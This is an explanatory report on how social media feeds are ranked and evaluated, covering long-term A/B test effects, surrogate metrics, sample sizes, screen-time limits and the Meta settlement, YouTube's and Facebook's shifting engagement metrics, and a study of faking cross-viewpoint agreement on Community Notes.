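Here h is the half-life, the time for half of the learned effect to appear. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users can take about a month to reach half its final size. In an invented example, a change immediately raises activity by 0.4%, and users eventually learn to be 1% less active, with a half-life of 30 days.

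| Time since the change | 1 week | 2 weeks | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on activity | +0.25% | +0.12% | −0.10% | −0.48% | −0.58% |

The effect turns from positive to negative on day 22, so a two-week test would make the change look beneficial even though it reduces activity from the fourth week on.

In the clearest real case, Facebook removed some quality terms from its value function for a random group of users. These terms lower the scores of posts such as clickbait and links to "ad farms," sites that exist mainly to show ads. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than users who had kept the quality terms.

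YouTube saw the reverse pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group. A team deciding at three weeks would have had good reason to cancel the change.

Both accounts are secondhand. The Facebook figures come from a leaked document and a journalist's book, and the YouTube figures come from an executive's account in a business book. Neither includes a margin of error or the size of the later effect, so they are better evidence that an effect can reverse over time than of how large the reversal is.

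An experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, suggests how this happens. Sigerson and colleagues describe how Bing deliberately gave some people worse results. They worked harder at refining their searches, which could be mistaken for engagement, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

The effects of most product changes do not reverse over time. In an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the two-week results led to the same launch decision as the two-month results 95% of the time. Microsoft looked for an experiment whose effect was statistically significant in one direction and later became significant in the other, but found none. The workshop's participants thought that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories.

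These figures are less reassuring for feeds than they look. Two months would have been too short to catch a reversal that appeared only at some point between one month and two years. Participants also said reversals are more common in certain areas, including pricing, aggressive monetization in games and changes to content quality. Teams trying to repair an engagement-ranked feed usually work on content quality, where the two-week test is least trustworthy.

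### Google's study of ad blindness

Google built a method to isolate and measure the learned effect. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) studied "ads blindness," in which people who have seen many poor ads on the search page become less likely to click on any ads. Good ads produce the opposite effect, "sightedness."

A long A/B test mixes the immediate effect of a change with the learned effect. If one group sees more ads than another for three months, it will click on more ads just because there are more of them, and this immediate effect varies with the season and with other updates. The learned effect is small enough to be hidden by that variation. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that no statistical adjustment solved this problem, so they changed the experiment.

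Their first solution was to end the experiment with a period in which both groups see the same ads. Any difference in clicking that remains must come from what people learned earlier. But the team gets no results until the treatment is over.

The second solution measures the learned effect every day. One group always sees the extra ads. Each morning, Google also draws a new random group from people who normally see the usual number of ads, and shows them the extra ads for that day only. Both groups see the same search pages that day but have different histories, so the difference in their behavior is the learned effect to date. The daily measurements form a curve. For ten different changes to Google's ads, the curves leveled off at about the same rate, and they rose or fell depending on the quality of the ads people had seen.

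Google acted on the results. In 2011 it changed the auction that decides which ads appear, so that an ad's score reflects its long-term effect on users and depends more on whether people are satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reports that this benefited both users and the business.

The evidence has gaps. Google tracked browser cookies rather than people, though Hohnhold and colleagues checked for the biases this could introduce. Each study took about three months, so the researchers had few data points for a model that predicts the learned effect. Three months may also be too short to show the full effect. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the effects of changing the number of ads on the music service Pandora could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

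### Sending fewer notifications

Notifications can lose their effect in the same way. Facebook ran an experiment for more than a year in which some users received only the notifications it considered relevant to them. Sigerson and colleagues report that time spent fell at first, but after a year these users were spending more time on Facebook than the control group.

Other companies have cut notifications without waiting a year, by changing how they choose which to send. A system that picks the notifications people are most likely to tap will send many to users who were about to open the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes a model for Instagram that instead estimates how much difference a notification makes. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that lowering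 the scores of repetitive notifications led to another significant cut and a higher rate of taps. The higher rate is limited evidence of a benefit, because dropping the least appealing notifications raises the average even if nobody's behavior changes.

An experiment at Twitter shows why companies are tempted to send more notifications. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) reports that raising the daily limit without any filter slightly increased daily active users. It also lowered the share of notifications that people opened. More people seemed to become unreachable, but too few did for the result to be statistically significant. With a filter that took later behavior into account, people opened a larger share.

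### Predicting the long run from the short run

No company can run 10,000 experiments for a year each. Most therefore use a surrogate, a short-run measurement that stands in for the long-run outcome. In its simplest form:

predicted long-run effect = b₁ · Δ₁ + b₂ · Δ₂ + … + bₖ · Δₖ

Each Δ is a change's measured effect on one short-run signal, and each b is how much the long-run outcome moves when that signal moves. Suppose a 1% rise in saved posts adds 0.1% to active users six months later, and a 1% rise in posts that people open and immediately abandon subtracts 0.2%. A team looking only at saves would launch a change that raises saves by 2% and abandoned posts by 3%, but its predicted effect on active users is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4%.

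The prediction is valid only if the change affects the long-run outcome entirely through the signals in the formula. If clickbait raises clicks and also erodes trust, a formula with a term for clicks and none for trust will predict a gain where there is a loss. The weights must also describe cause and effect. People with a lot of free time save more posts and return more often, so the two are correlated even if persuading someone to save a post does nothing to bring them back. Finally, weights learned from one kind of change must hold for the kind being evaluated. Sigerson and colleagues warn against applying a formula from notification experiments to ranking experiments. Their example of abuse is a team that knows its company measures activity on day seven and sends everyone a notification every seven days.

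Permanent changes violate the first condition almost by definition, because a new ranking keeps affecting people after the test ends. The workshop's participants still found surrogates useful, because a team deciding whether to launch needs to know whether the effect is positive or negative more than it needs the exact size.

Companies can learn the weights from past experiments, which avoids the problem of free time but introduces another. In any experiment, chance will put slightly keener users in one group, and they will score higher on both the short-run signal and the long-run outcome. Across hundreds of experiments whose true effects are tiny or zero, the signal and the outcome will therefore appear to be linked. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and measure the signal in one half and the outcome in the other, so that chance differences in the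 signal are unrelated to those in the outcome.

Participants found that a complicated formula for predicting the long-term effect often does no better than taking the early effect on the same metric, such as daily active users in week two, and multiplying it by a constant if necessary. If the gap between the current and final effect halves every month, only about 28% of the final effect has appeared after two weeks, so the constant would be about 3.6. But multiplying by a positive number can't change the sign of the effect, so this method would have failed in both the Facebook and YouTube cases.

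### Pinterest's downstream rewards

A surrogate can also go into the value function. The current example is Pinterest, where people browse and save pictures, or "pins." In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) first looked for behavior that precedes a lasting return. They took users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and tried to identify the roughly 4% who would be active on at least three days in each of the next two.

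The researchers tested around a thousand candidate signals. When their model compared a user who became more active with one who did not, it correctly identified which was which 65 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Skimming many topics looked like a good sign, but became a bad one after the researchers adjusted for how many pins a user had seen. Saving pins and following a trail from one pin to related ones remained good signs.

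They turned these findings into a reward for whatever happens after a user opens a recommended pin:

reward = r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + …

Each r is the value of the user's action at that step, and γ is a number up to 1 that gives later steps less credit. If a save is worth 1 and γ is 0.8, a pin that leads to saves at the first and third steps earns 1 + 0.64 = 1.64. A pin earns nothing if the user opens it and then leaves the app. The ranking model learns to predict this reward, and engineers weight the prediction so that immediate engagement stays level while measures of retention rise.

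In tests on Pinterest's home feed, rewarding downloads and screenshots raised "successful sessions," visits with at least one meaningful action, by 0.36%. Wang and colleagues also report a 0.1% rise in weekly active users from this kind of reward. Another signal penalized pins that people opened and left within one second. Its first version improved the home feed's overall figures, but longer measurement showed that engagement and retention fell among less regular users. Part of the home feed's gain also came from drawing activity away from other parts of the app. Pinterest shortened the threshold to half a second for the less regular users, and in a month-long test the trends in active users were positive for both them and more regular users.

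That failed first launch is a good argument for longer tests, but the home feed tests mostly ran for three to four weeks. The case for benefits beyond that depends on two correlations. Deeper actions go with longer sessions, and longer sessions go with a quicker return. Someone with a free weekend would show the same pattern regardless of the ranking. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, a paper on an earlier Pinterest project that rewarded saves people later came back to, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that active users may simply return sooner.

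Alibaba has tried to address this weakness. *DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signal can predict a long-run outcome well even if a ranking that raises the signal does little for the outcome. Alibaba therefore trains its shopping search to favor the combination of signals with the largest estimated effect on a user's later purchases. Sales rose by 0.36% in a 41-day test. The estimated effects still come from a model trained on ordinary user records, so unmeasured differences between users could bias them too.

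### How many users it takes

Long-run effects are small, and small effects require large groups. For two groups of equal size, the usual rule of thumb is:

users per group ≈ 16 / d²

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 16/d² users in each group. With n users in each group, the random error in the difference between the two averages is √(2/n) standard deviations, and the effect must be about 2.8 times that error. Solving d = 2.8 · √(2/n) for n gives 15.7/d².

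A holdout is usually much smaller than the group it is compared with. If the comparison group is so large that its sampling error is negligible, the holdout can reach the same precision with half as many users as it would need if the groups were equal in size.

| Effect (sd) | Users per group, equal groups | Users in a small holdout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 3,200 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
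| 0.001 | 16 million | 8 million |

The last row is realistic for retention. If half of all users are active on a given day, the standard deviation of that yes-or-no outcome is 0.5, so a rise of 0.1%, from 50% to 50.05%, is an effect of 0.001 standard deviations. Jiang and colleagues found a gain of 0.1% in active users in a two-month test that included 24 million people. Companies need fewer people if they average over many days and adjust for each user's past activity, but a small platform can't measure an effect of this size.

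Survey outcomes need even larger groups because the rule counts only people who answer. If 2% respond, getting 40,000 answers per group requires asking two million people in each. Facebook's 2018 survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being. It could have detected an effect of about 0.018 standard deviations if the groups were equal in size.

The same arithmetic applies to harm to a minority of users. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations on one user in ten averages 0.02 standard deviations across all users, which takes 40,000 users per group to detect. A company that already knew which users were vulnerable could detect the effect with 400 of them per group.

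### What a holdout misses

A holdout group gets part of a change's benefit when creators adapt to the new ranking. If YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos for 99% of viewers and channels make fewer of them, the 1% in the holdout group will also find fewer to watch, so comparing the two groups understates the effect. Hohnhold and colleagues note that experiments on users likewise can't measure how advertisers or publishers react to a change in ads.

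Users also affect each other. If a new ranking leads people to write more comments, their friends in the holdout group receive those comments too. Both groups may also share a model that learns from everyone's clicks. To measure such effects, a company would have to change the ranking for whole communities or countries and compare them with others.

The people in an experiment may not represent future users. Someone who opens the app once a month may never enter a two-week test, and Sigerson and colleagues note that infrequent users can react differently from heavy users.

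### Retention is also a proxy

Companies nearly always compare retention at the end of a holdout, however long it runs. Retention is a better proxy than clicks because people who feel cheated by a feed can stop opening it. But people also open apps out of habit, and a product can strengthen that habit without becoming more useful.

Pinterest ran an experiment for more than a year on badges, the small markers on an app's icon that signal something new. Sigerson and colleagues report that badges raised daily active users by 7% at first and that the effect later shrank to 2.5%. Badges were a clear success by the standard of long-run retention, but the experiment doesn't show whether users benefited from the extra visits.

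Retention also doesn't penalize everything critics object to. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham separates low-quality posts, such as clickbait and spam, from sensitive ones, such as hate speech and partisan attacks. Low-quality posts eventually drive users away, so a long enough holdout will detect the loss. Sensitive posts typically attract users and increase retention, so a longer test would only strengthen the commercial case for showing them.

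Facebook's ad-free holdout allows a rare comparison of how much people use a service with how much they value it. In 2022, nine years after the holdout began, Collis and colleagues measured how much 53,166 users in 13 countries would need to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who did not, but the typical amounts for the two groups were $31.04 and $31.95, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Time spent may be a poor guide to what a service is worth to people. The study can't quite establish this, because its margin of error extends to $3.06, which leaves room for a 9.4% drop in value (about $3.00). The amount people ask for is also an imperfect measure of benefit, since someone with a strong habit might demand a lot of money to break it.

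## Hidden like counts, break reminders and time limits

Well-being tools such as hidden like counts and time limits don't change how a feed is ranked, so they can't improve what is in it. If Instagram hides the number of likes under a photo, its software still predicts who will like the photo and ranks it accordingly. With a one-hour limit, the same software still chooses the posts the user sees before the app locks.

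### Hiding like counts

Instagram and Facebook tested hidden like counts under the name Project Daisy. In the prototype, people could see the likes on their own posts but not on anyone else's. Meta hoped that teenagers in particular would compare themselves with others less and worry less about posts that got few likes.

The measured benefits were small. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Instagram study in which hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being. If 20% of users had reported such comparisons before, a 2% reduction would lower that share to 19.6%.

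Grosser argues in *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt* that Instagram designed a test that was bound to find little. Comment counts and other numbers stayed on the screen, and people could not fully hide their own likes, so the result doesn't settle what a feed without any numbers would do. But the pictures also prompt comparison, so removing more numbers might not have helped much either.

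Hiding likes also had drawbacks. According to leaked Meta documents, Instagram's revenue fell by about 1% during the test, with a margin of error nearly as large. Some users complained that they could no longer tell which posts were popular. In May 2021 Instagram released the feature as an opt-in setting, explaining that some people had found hidden counts beneficial and others had found them annoying.

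The default largely determined how many people hid like counts. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 0.72% of people hide the counts when they have to opt in, but 35% leave them hidden when that is the default. The other 65% turn the counts back on. If the two groups of users were otherwise alike, fewer than 1% cared enough about hiding the counts to change the setting, and about two-thirds cared enough about seeing them. The remaining third would have kept either setting, so Instagram was deciding for them whichever default it chose.

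### Reminders that are easy to ignore

Instagram's Take a Break, launched in December 2021, lets people set reminders to stop scrolling. In August 2026, when 29 US states took Meta to trial over its effects on children, jurors saw internal figures that put the tool's adoption rate at 1.8%, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*. The rate for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications late at night, was 8.7%. Even if everyone who adopted Take a Break had cut their time on Instagram by a quarter, average use would have fallen by less than half a percent.

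In March 2023, TikTok began giving users under 18 a 60-minute daily limit by default, which avoided the problem of low adoption. Teenagers who reach the limit have to enter a passcode to continue, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) cites internal documents in which the tool reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a fall of 1.4%. With an average so far above 60 minutes, many teenagers must have entered the passcode or disabled the limit. The European Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok's time tools are too easy to dismiss, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026).

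### Limits that people set for themselves

Daily time limits, a stricter tool, had a much larger effect in a randomized experiment reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. All participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded how long they used each app. It also offered daily time limits to a randomly chosen group.

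Participants chose their own limit for each app, and any change took effect only the next day. When they reached a limit, Phone Dashboard closed the app. Some could extend the limit immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all.

Limits were optional, but 89% of the group set one low enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. Over 12 weeks, access to the tool reduced their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Their limits would have cut about 53 minutes a day from their earlier use if they had always kept to them. The actual reduction was smaller mainly because they often extended their limits.

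People moved about 12 of the 22 minutes to other apps on the same phone, where they had been less likely to set limits. They also reported spending about 4 more minutes on the six restricted services on other devices, though that estimate is less certain. Together, these figures suggest that screen time fell by a net 6 minutes or so a day. The tool may still have been useful to them, because the restricted apps were among those they most wanted to use less.

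The group with limits reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than they intended. An index of well-being rose by 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Improvements across all the survey measures were two to three times larger among people who had shown more interest in cutting down at the start. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which is good evidence that many wanted help with self-control.

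### How much use comes from habit and weak self-control?

Allcott and colleagues treat digital addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using an app today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow, and self-control problems, where people use it more than they would have chosen in advance. Habit alone need not be harmful, since people can also form a habit of calling a friend.

The researchers measured habit by paying a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six services over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

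Each minute cut during the paid period thus led to a cut of 0.34 minutes in the next period and 0.21 in the one after. If the effect keeps shrinking at the same rate, an improvement in self-control that lasts will eventually reduce use by this multiple of its immediate effect:

1 + 0.34 + 0.21 + 0.14 + … ≈ 1.9

Multiplying the 22 minutes from the time limits by 1.9 gives about 42 minutes a day. The researchers' full model gives an average of 48 minutes, or 31% of participants' original use, but the amount varies widely. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

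The 48-minute figure depends on the model, unlike the measured 22 minutes. The effect of the limits shrank slightly over the 12 weeks, to 19 minutes in the last week, although it should have grown if habits amplified it. People may have lost motivation as their habits weakened, which would hide the amplification, but the experiment can't confirm that.

The results may also be hard to reproduce in an ordinary app. The participants had volunteered for a study of their phone use during the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them step by step through choosing limits that matched their ideal screen time. The researchers expect that simply offering the tool would have had a smaller effect, and Instagram's experience with Take a Break supports this.

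### What makes a limit work

A strict limit can backfire if it stops someone from answering an urgent message and they delete the tool. A limit that users can dismiss with one tap hardly restrains anyone. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest that a short delay could be a good compromise, because people choose differently when their choice takes effect a few minutes later.

A delay before people can override a time limit can filter out impulsive use while still allowing for real needs. Suppose someone reaches their limit on Instagram when their urge to continue rates 10 on an invented scale and the sleep they would lose rates 6. If they can override the limit instantly, they continue. If they have to wait two minutes and the urge halves every minute, it falls to 2.5, and they would rather stop. Someone who needs the app to find a friend's address, which still rates 8 after two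 minutes, continues after the wait.

Apps such as One Sec and ScreenZen apply the same principle by adding a pause before another app opens. Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, the tools built into most phones, let people override a limit immediately. Allcott and colleagues assigned the different delays at random, so their experiment can show how long a wait needs to be. They are analyzing that comparison in a separate study, listed as forthcoming.

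| Tool | Who turns it on | How to continue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram's Take a Break | The user | Ignore the reminder | 1.8% adoption |
| TikTok's limit for teenagers | TikTok, by default | Enter a passcode | Use down 1.4% |
| Phone Dashboard | The user, with guidance | For most users, wait or stop for the day | Use of six services down 16% |

TikTok's result shows that a default can reach almost everyone and still change very little. Phone Dashboard did better with limits that people chose and could not easily undo. These were different products tested on different people, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the delay and how much from the choice. Comparing adults who joined a study with teenagers who received a prompt is especially risky.

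Voluntary limits may also do little to protect teenagers. Allcott and colleagues note that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, so they may have little interest in limiting their use. For adults, they suggest that apps could either regularly prompt users to set a limit or start with a default limit that users can adjust.

### The charge that these tools are public relations

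The documents about TikTok's 60-minute limit are some of the strongest evidence for this criticism. OPB reports that TikTok measured the tool's success by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage," rather than by whether teenagers spent less time on the app. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, Kentucky alleges in a lawsuit that TikTok planned to reconsider the design if it cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. A reduction as large as Phone Dashboard's would have exceeded that threshold.

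In December 2021, the day before Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified to Congress, Meta said in a post published under his name that more than 90% of teenagers who set break reminders kept them on. Mosseri admitted at the 2026 trial that Meta had not disclosed how few people set them. If 1.8% of users set reminders and 90% of those kept them on, about 1.6% of users had them on.

SBS also reports that George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's safety features in 2022 and 2023, testified that Meta's leadership did not approve turning on Quiet Mode by default for younger teenagers. He said that turning on the safety features by default would have noticeably reduced engagement. The complaint by the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) similarly alleges that Meta rejected measures it knew could reduce harm to young people, including Project Daisy, its plan to hide like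 counts.

Meta replies that its practices have changed. Mosseri testified that use of the tools has risen significantly and that Instagram turned them on by default in Teen Accounts, launched in 2024. A Meta spokesperson quoted in TechDaily's *Meta Loses Two Landmark Cases, Paving the Way for More Lawsuits* said the company no longer sets goals for how much time teenagers spend on its apps. Instagram's *Using research to improve your experience* presents the option to hide like counts as a response to research and expert feedback.

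Much of the evidence against the companies comes from documents that opposing lawyers selected, and a company that wants good publicity can still build something useful. But a company that wanted teenagers to spend less time on its app would presumably measure whether they did, and would try again after their use fell by only a minute and a half. Kentucky says TikTok did not try to improve the tool.

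Many other child-safety tools have also failed independent tests. Researchers writing for the Social Science Research Council tested 86 features that four platforms advertised and judged 51 of them to be broken, missing or buried in the settings. They also considered whether a child could realistically use each feature, so a feature could fail even if it worked as described.

### Limits that only a parent can loosen

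The trial ended early when Meta agreed to a settlement, which a federal judge entered on August 26, 2026. Meta denies the allegations and any liability. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) sets out the terms. By default, users under 18 in the participating states will get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, and will not be able to use the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta must also hide like counts from them, on their own posts and other people's. Only a supervising parent can loosen these defaults.

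Before the two hours are up, Meta must interrupt teenagers with pauses at 60 and 90 minutes, and show a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use. The pauses are due by late December 2026 and the other product changes about two months later, so their effects are not yet known. Meta must give an independent auditor data on how the pauses perform, with separate figures for heavier users.

A limit of this length would mainly affect heavy users. In TikTok's test, the average teenager used the app for less than two hours even without the tool. The settlement also excludes messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes from the count, but Meta may not suggest switching to either when time runs out. Meta must add up a teenager's use across all the accounts it can link.

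These rules can't stop teenagers from moving to another company's app, as participants did in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. To address this, the settlement's terms become stricter if Snap, TikTok and YouTube come under equivalent ones. Meta's limit would then drop to one hour per app, and the nightly block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

In ABC News' *Meta's new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026), Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, objects that the recommendations themselves can still do harm, and compares the limit to allowing two hours of cigarettes a day. The settlement also offers teenagers a chronological feed of accounts they follow, but they or their parents have to choose it.

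Meta must offer teenagers this choice soon after it identifies their account and again every 90 days, unless they turn the reminders off. It may not preselect an answer. Such prompts can lead more people to use a setting. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that making its ranking controls more prominent had increased their use as much as tenfold. But if only 1% of teenagers would have found the setting themselves, even a tenfold increase would leave 90% of them with the personalized feed.

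## What happens when the replacement metric becomes the target

Survey answers, cross-group approval and retention are also proxies, so Goodhart's law still applies when a platform ranks by them. The ranking still favors posts with mistakenly high scores, and creators still adapt to whatever it rewards. A replacement metric can also become less reliable because organized groups supply false signals, or because the company's own teams launch whatever raises the number, including changes that do nothing for users.

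### How much a weak predictor can achieve

The survey models that Cunningham and colleagues describe typically reach a correlation of only about 0.2 with users' real answers. To see what such a weak predictor can achieve, suppose that scores and true value both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of ρ. In standard deviations above the average post:

average true value of selected posts = ρ · average score of selected posts

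The top 1% of posts by score average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.2 between score and true value, their true value averages only 0.2 × 2.67 = 0.53 standard deviations above the mean.

| Correlation | True value of the top 1% (sd) | True value of the top 0.01% (sd) | Share of the top 1% that is worse than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 29% |
| 0.4 | 1.07 | 1.58 | 12% |
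| 0.8 | 2.13 | 3.17 | Under 0.1% |

Selecting a hundred times more strictly raises the first figure from 0.53 to 0.79, while doubling the correlation raises it to 1.07. A company with a weak survey model therefore gains more from improving the model than from selecting more strictly on its predictions.

The real gain could be smaller because the 0.2 describes how well the model predicts answers, which are an imperfect measure of value. If answers correlate at 0.6 with value, and the predictions are related to value only through the answers, the correlation between predictions and value is 0.12 and the gain falls to 0.32. The normal distribution also rules out the extreme errors that can make selection harmful. And companies mostly have data on posts their feeds have already selected, which, as Cunningham and colleagues warn, can hide how quality and engagement are related among all candidates.

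The calculation treats the supply of posts as fixed, which is its largest omission. If creators find ways to raise their scores that have nothing to do with value, and this doubles the variance of the scores, a correlation of 0.2 falls to 0.14 and the gain from picking the top 1% falls from 0.53 to 0.38.

### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time to satisfaction

When Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the team prioritized video views above everything else. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) describes how engineers set a machine-learning system to maximize clicks, and views surged. But users were hopping from video to video, and each click counted as a success even when the video disappointed them. Someone looking for footage of a fight, for example, might click on a picture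 of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight.

In March 2012 YouTube made watch time the leading signal for its recommendations but still considered clicks, according to its *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012). Views fell by about 20% in one day. Business Insider reports that just as many people kept visiting and that watch time rose significantly. Most videos with misleading thumbnails and titles started to disappear, according to Businessworld. Goodrow recalled a call from a creator who had quit his job to make such videos and said he could no longer pay his mortgage.

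Watch time was a better proxy than clicks because a misleading title can't keep viewers watching for ten minutes after they click. Creators soon tried to exploit it anyway. In a 2012 post, YouTube said some were shortening their videos so viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others were lengthening theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told them neither tactic would work reliably because it was optimizing for the length of the whole viewing session.

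Longer videos still did well in YouTube's recommendations. Pew Research Center (2018) followed chains of five recommended videos and found that the first videos averaged nine and a half minutes and the last averaged nearly 15. The analysis does not show whether viewers got less out of the longer videos. YouTube had also changed its goal again by the time of the study.

In 2016 YouTube refocused its recommendations on satisfaction, which it measured using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* that critics inside and outside the company thought watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. YouTube had also introduced an internal metric called "quality watch time," which influenced search results, advertising and creators' pay, although the company was still working out how to define quality.

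Satisfaction also had weaknesses as a metric. Loyal fans tend to like a star's videos and give them very positive survey answers. A channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes on its latest videos, according to a Stanford researcher quoted by Bergen and Shaw. Viewers have also coordinated dislikes and negative survey answers to sabotage videos. YouTube's own video reviewing 2018 drew a large number of dislikes from people angry about its policies toward creators.

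The enthusiastic fans are a harder problem than the saboteurs, because their answers are sincere and a better prediction model would reproduce them more accurately. YouTube responded by letting human evaluators' judgments override satisfaction for some topics. In 2019 it began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. YouTube says this led Americans to spend 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. It also set a goal of keeping views of borderline videos that come from recommendations below 0.5% of all views. If the company counts those views with the same classifier it uses to demote the videos, any video the classifier misses will be neither demoted nor counted.

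### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favor interaction with friends and family over passively consumed posts and videos. He cited research on well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

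The new metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave each kind of interaction a number of points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. KEYT reports that Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and used the answers to help tune the weights for relationships. According to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), emoji reactions had already counted five times as much as likes since 2017. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that this applied to all five new reactions, including "love," not just anger.

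The change mostly worked for Facebook. In tests in August 2018, time spent was down as predicted, comments were falling more slowly, and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Posts shared by close connections were also more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful.

Users benefited very little. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 holdout test in which the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5% (from 20% to 20.1% of users, for example). The survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being, and other measures of satisfaction with the feed barely moved. Hagey and Horwitz report that many users surveyed that summer said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

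Publishers learned what earned points. In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a post listing things that white people are "guilty of saying." It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook counted all of them as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform.

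Political parties made similar complaints. One party's social media team in Poland estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard much the same in Taiwan and India. Nieman Lab (2021) also describes a 2019 report that found the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns.

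Much of this evidence comes from people with an interest in the outcome. BuzzFeed lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs attack ads may prefer to blame an algorithm. A Facebook spokesman also pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. But the accounts came from several countries, they match the effects one would expect from the weights, and Facebook's data scientists took them seriously. The holdout test could not have settled the matter, because people in both groups saw posts from publishers who had already adapted.

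Facebook undid parts of the system over the next few years. It had been raising a post's score if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that weakening this boost reduced false content, and in the spring of 2020 Facebook weakened it for political and health posts. When staff proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg said he was open to testing it but would not launch it if it substantially reduced MSI, the metric Facebook had introduced to make the feed healthier.

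Facebook later went further and cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, with no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. In 2021 it also gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president who oversaw the feed's ranking, said the reason was that the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive topics.

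### Manufacturing agreement on Community Notes

Bridging is harder to manipulate than a simple vote because many approvals from one side count for little. But X publishes the code for Community Notes and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so an attacker can study exactly what the algorithm rewards. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Stanford and X, examines how a small group could fake agreement between opposing sides.

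The algorithm infers a rater's viewpoint entirely from past ratings, so someone who controls several accounts can make them appear to hold different viewpoints by giving each a different rating history. In a simulation, 100 accounts each rated 100 existing notes as a person with an assigned viewpoint would have, and the algorithm placed the accounts across most of the spectrum. If accounts like these all rate one note as helpful, the algorithm counts their ratings as agreement between people with opposing viewpoints.

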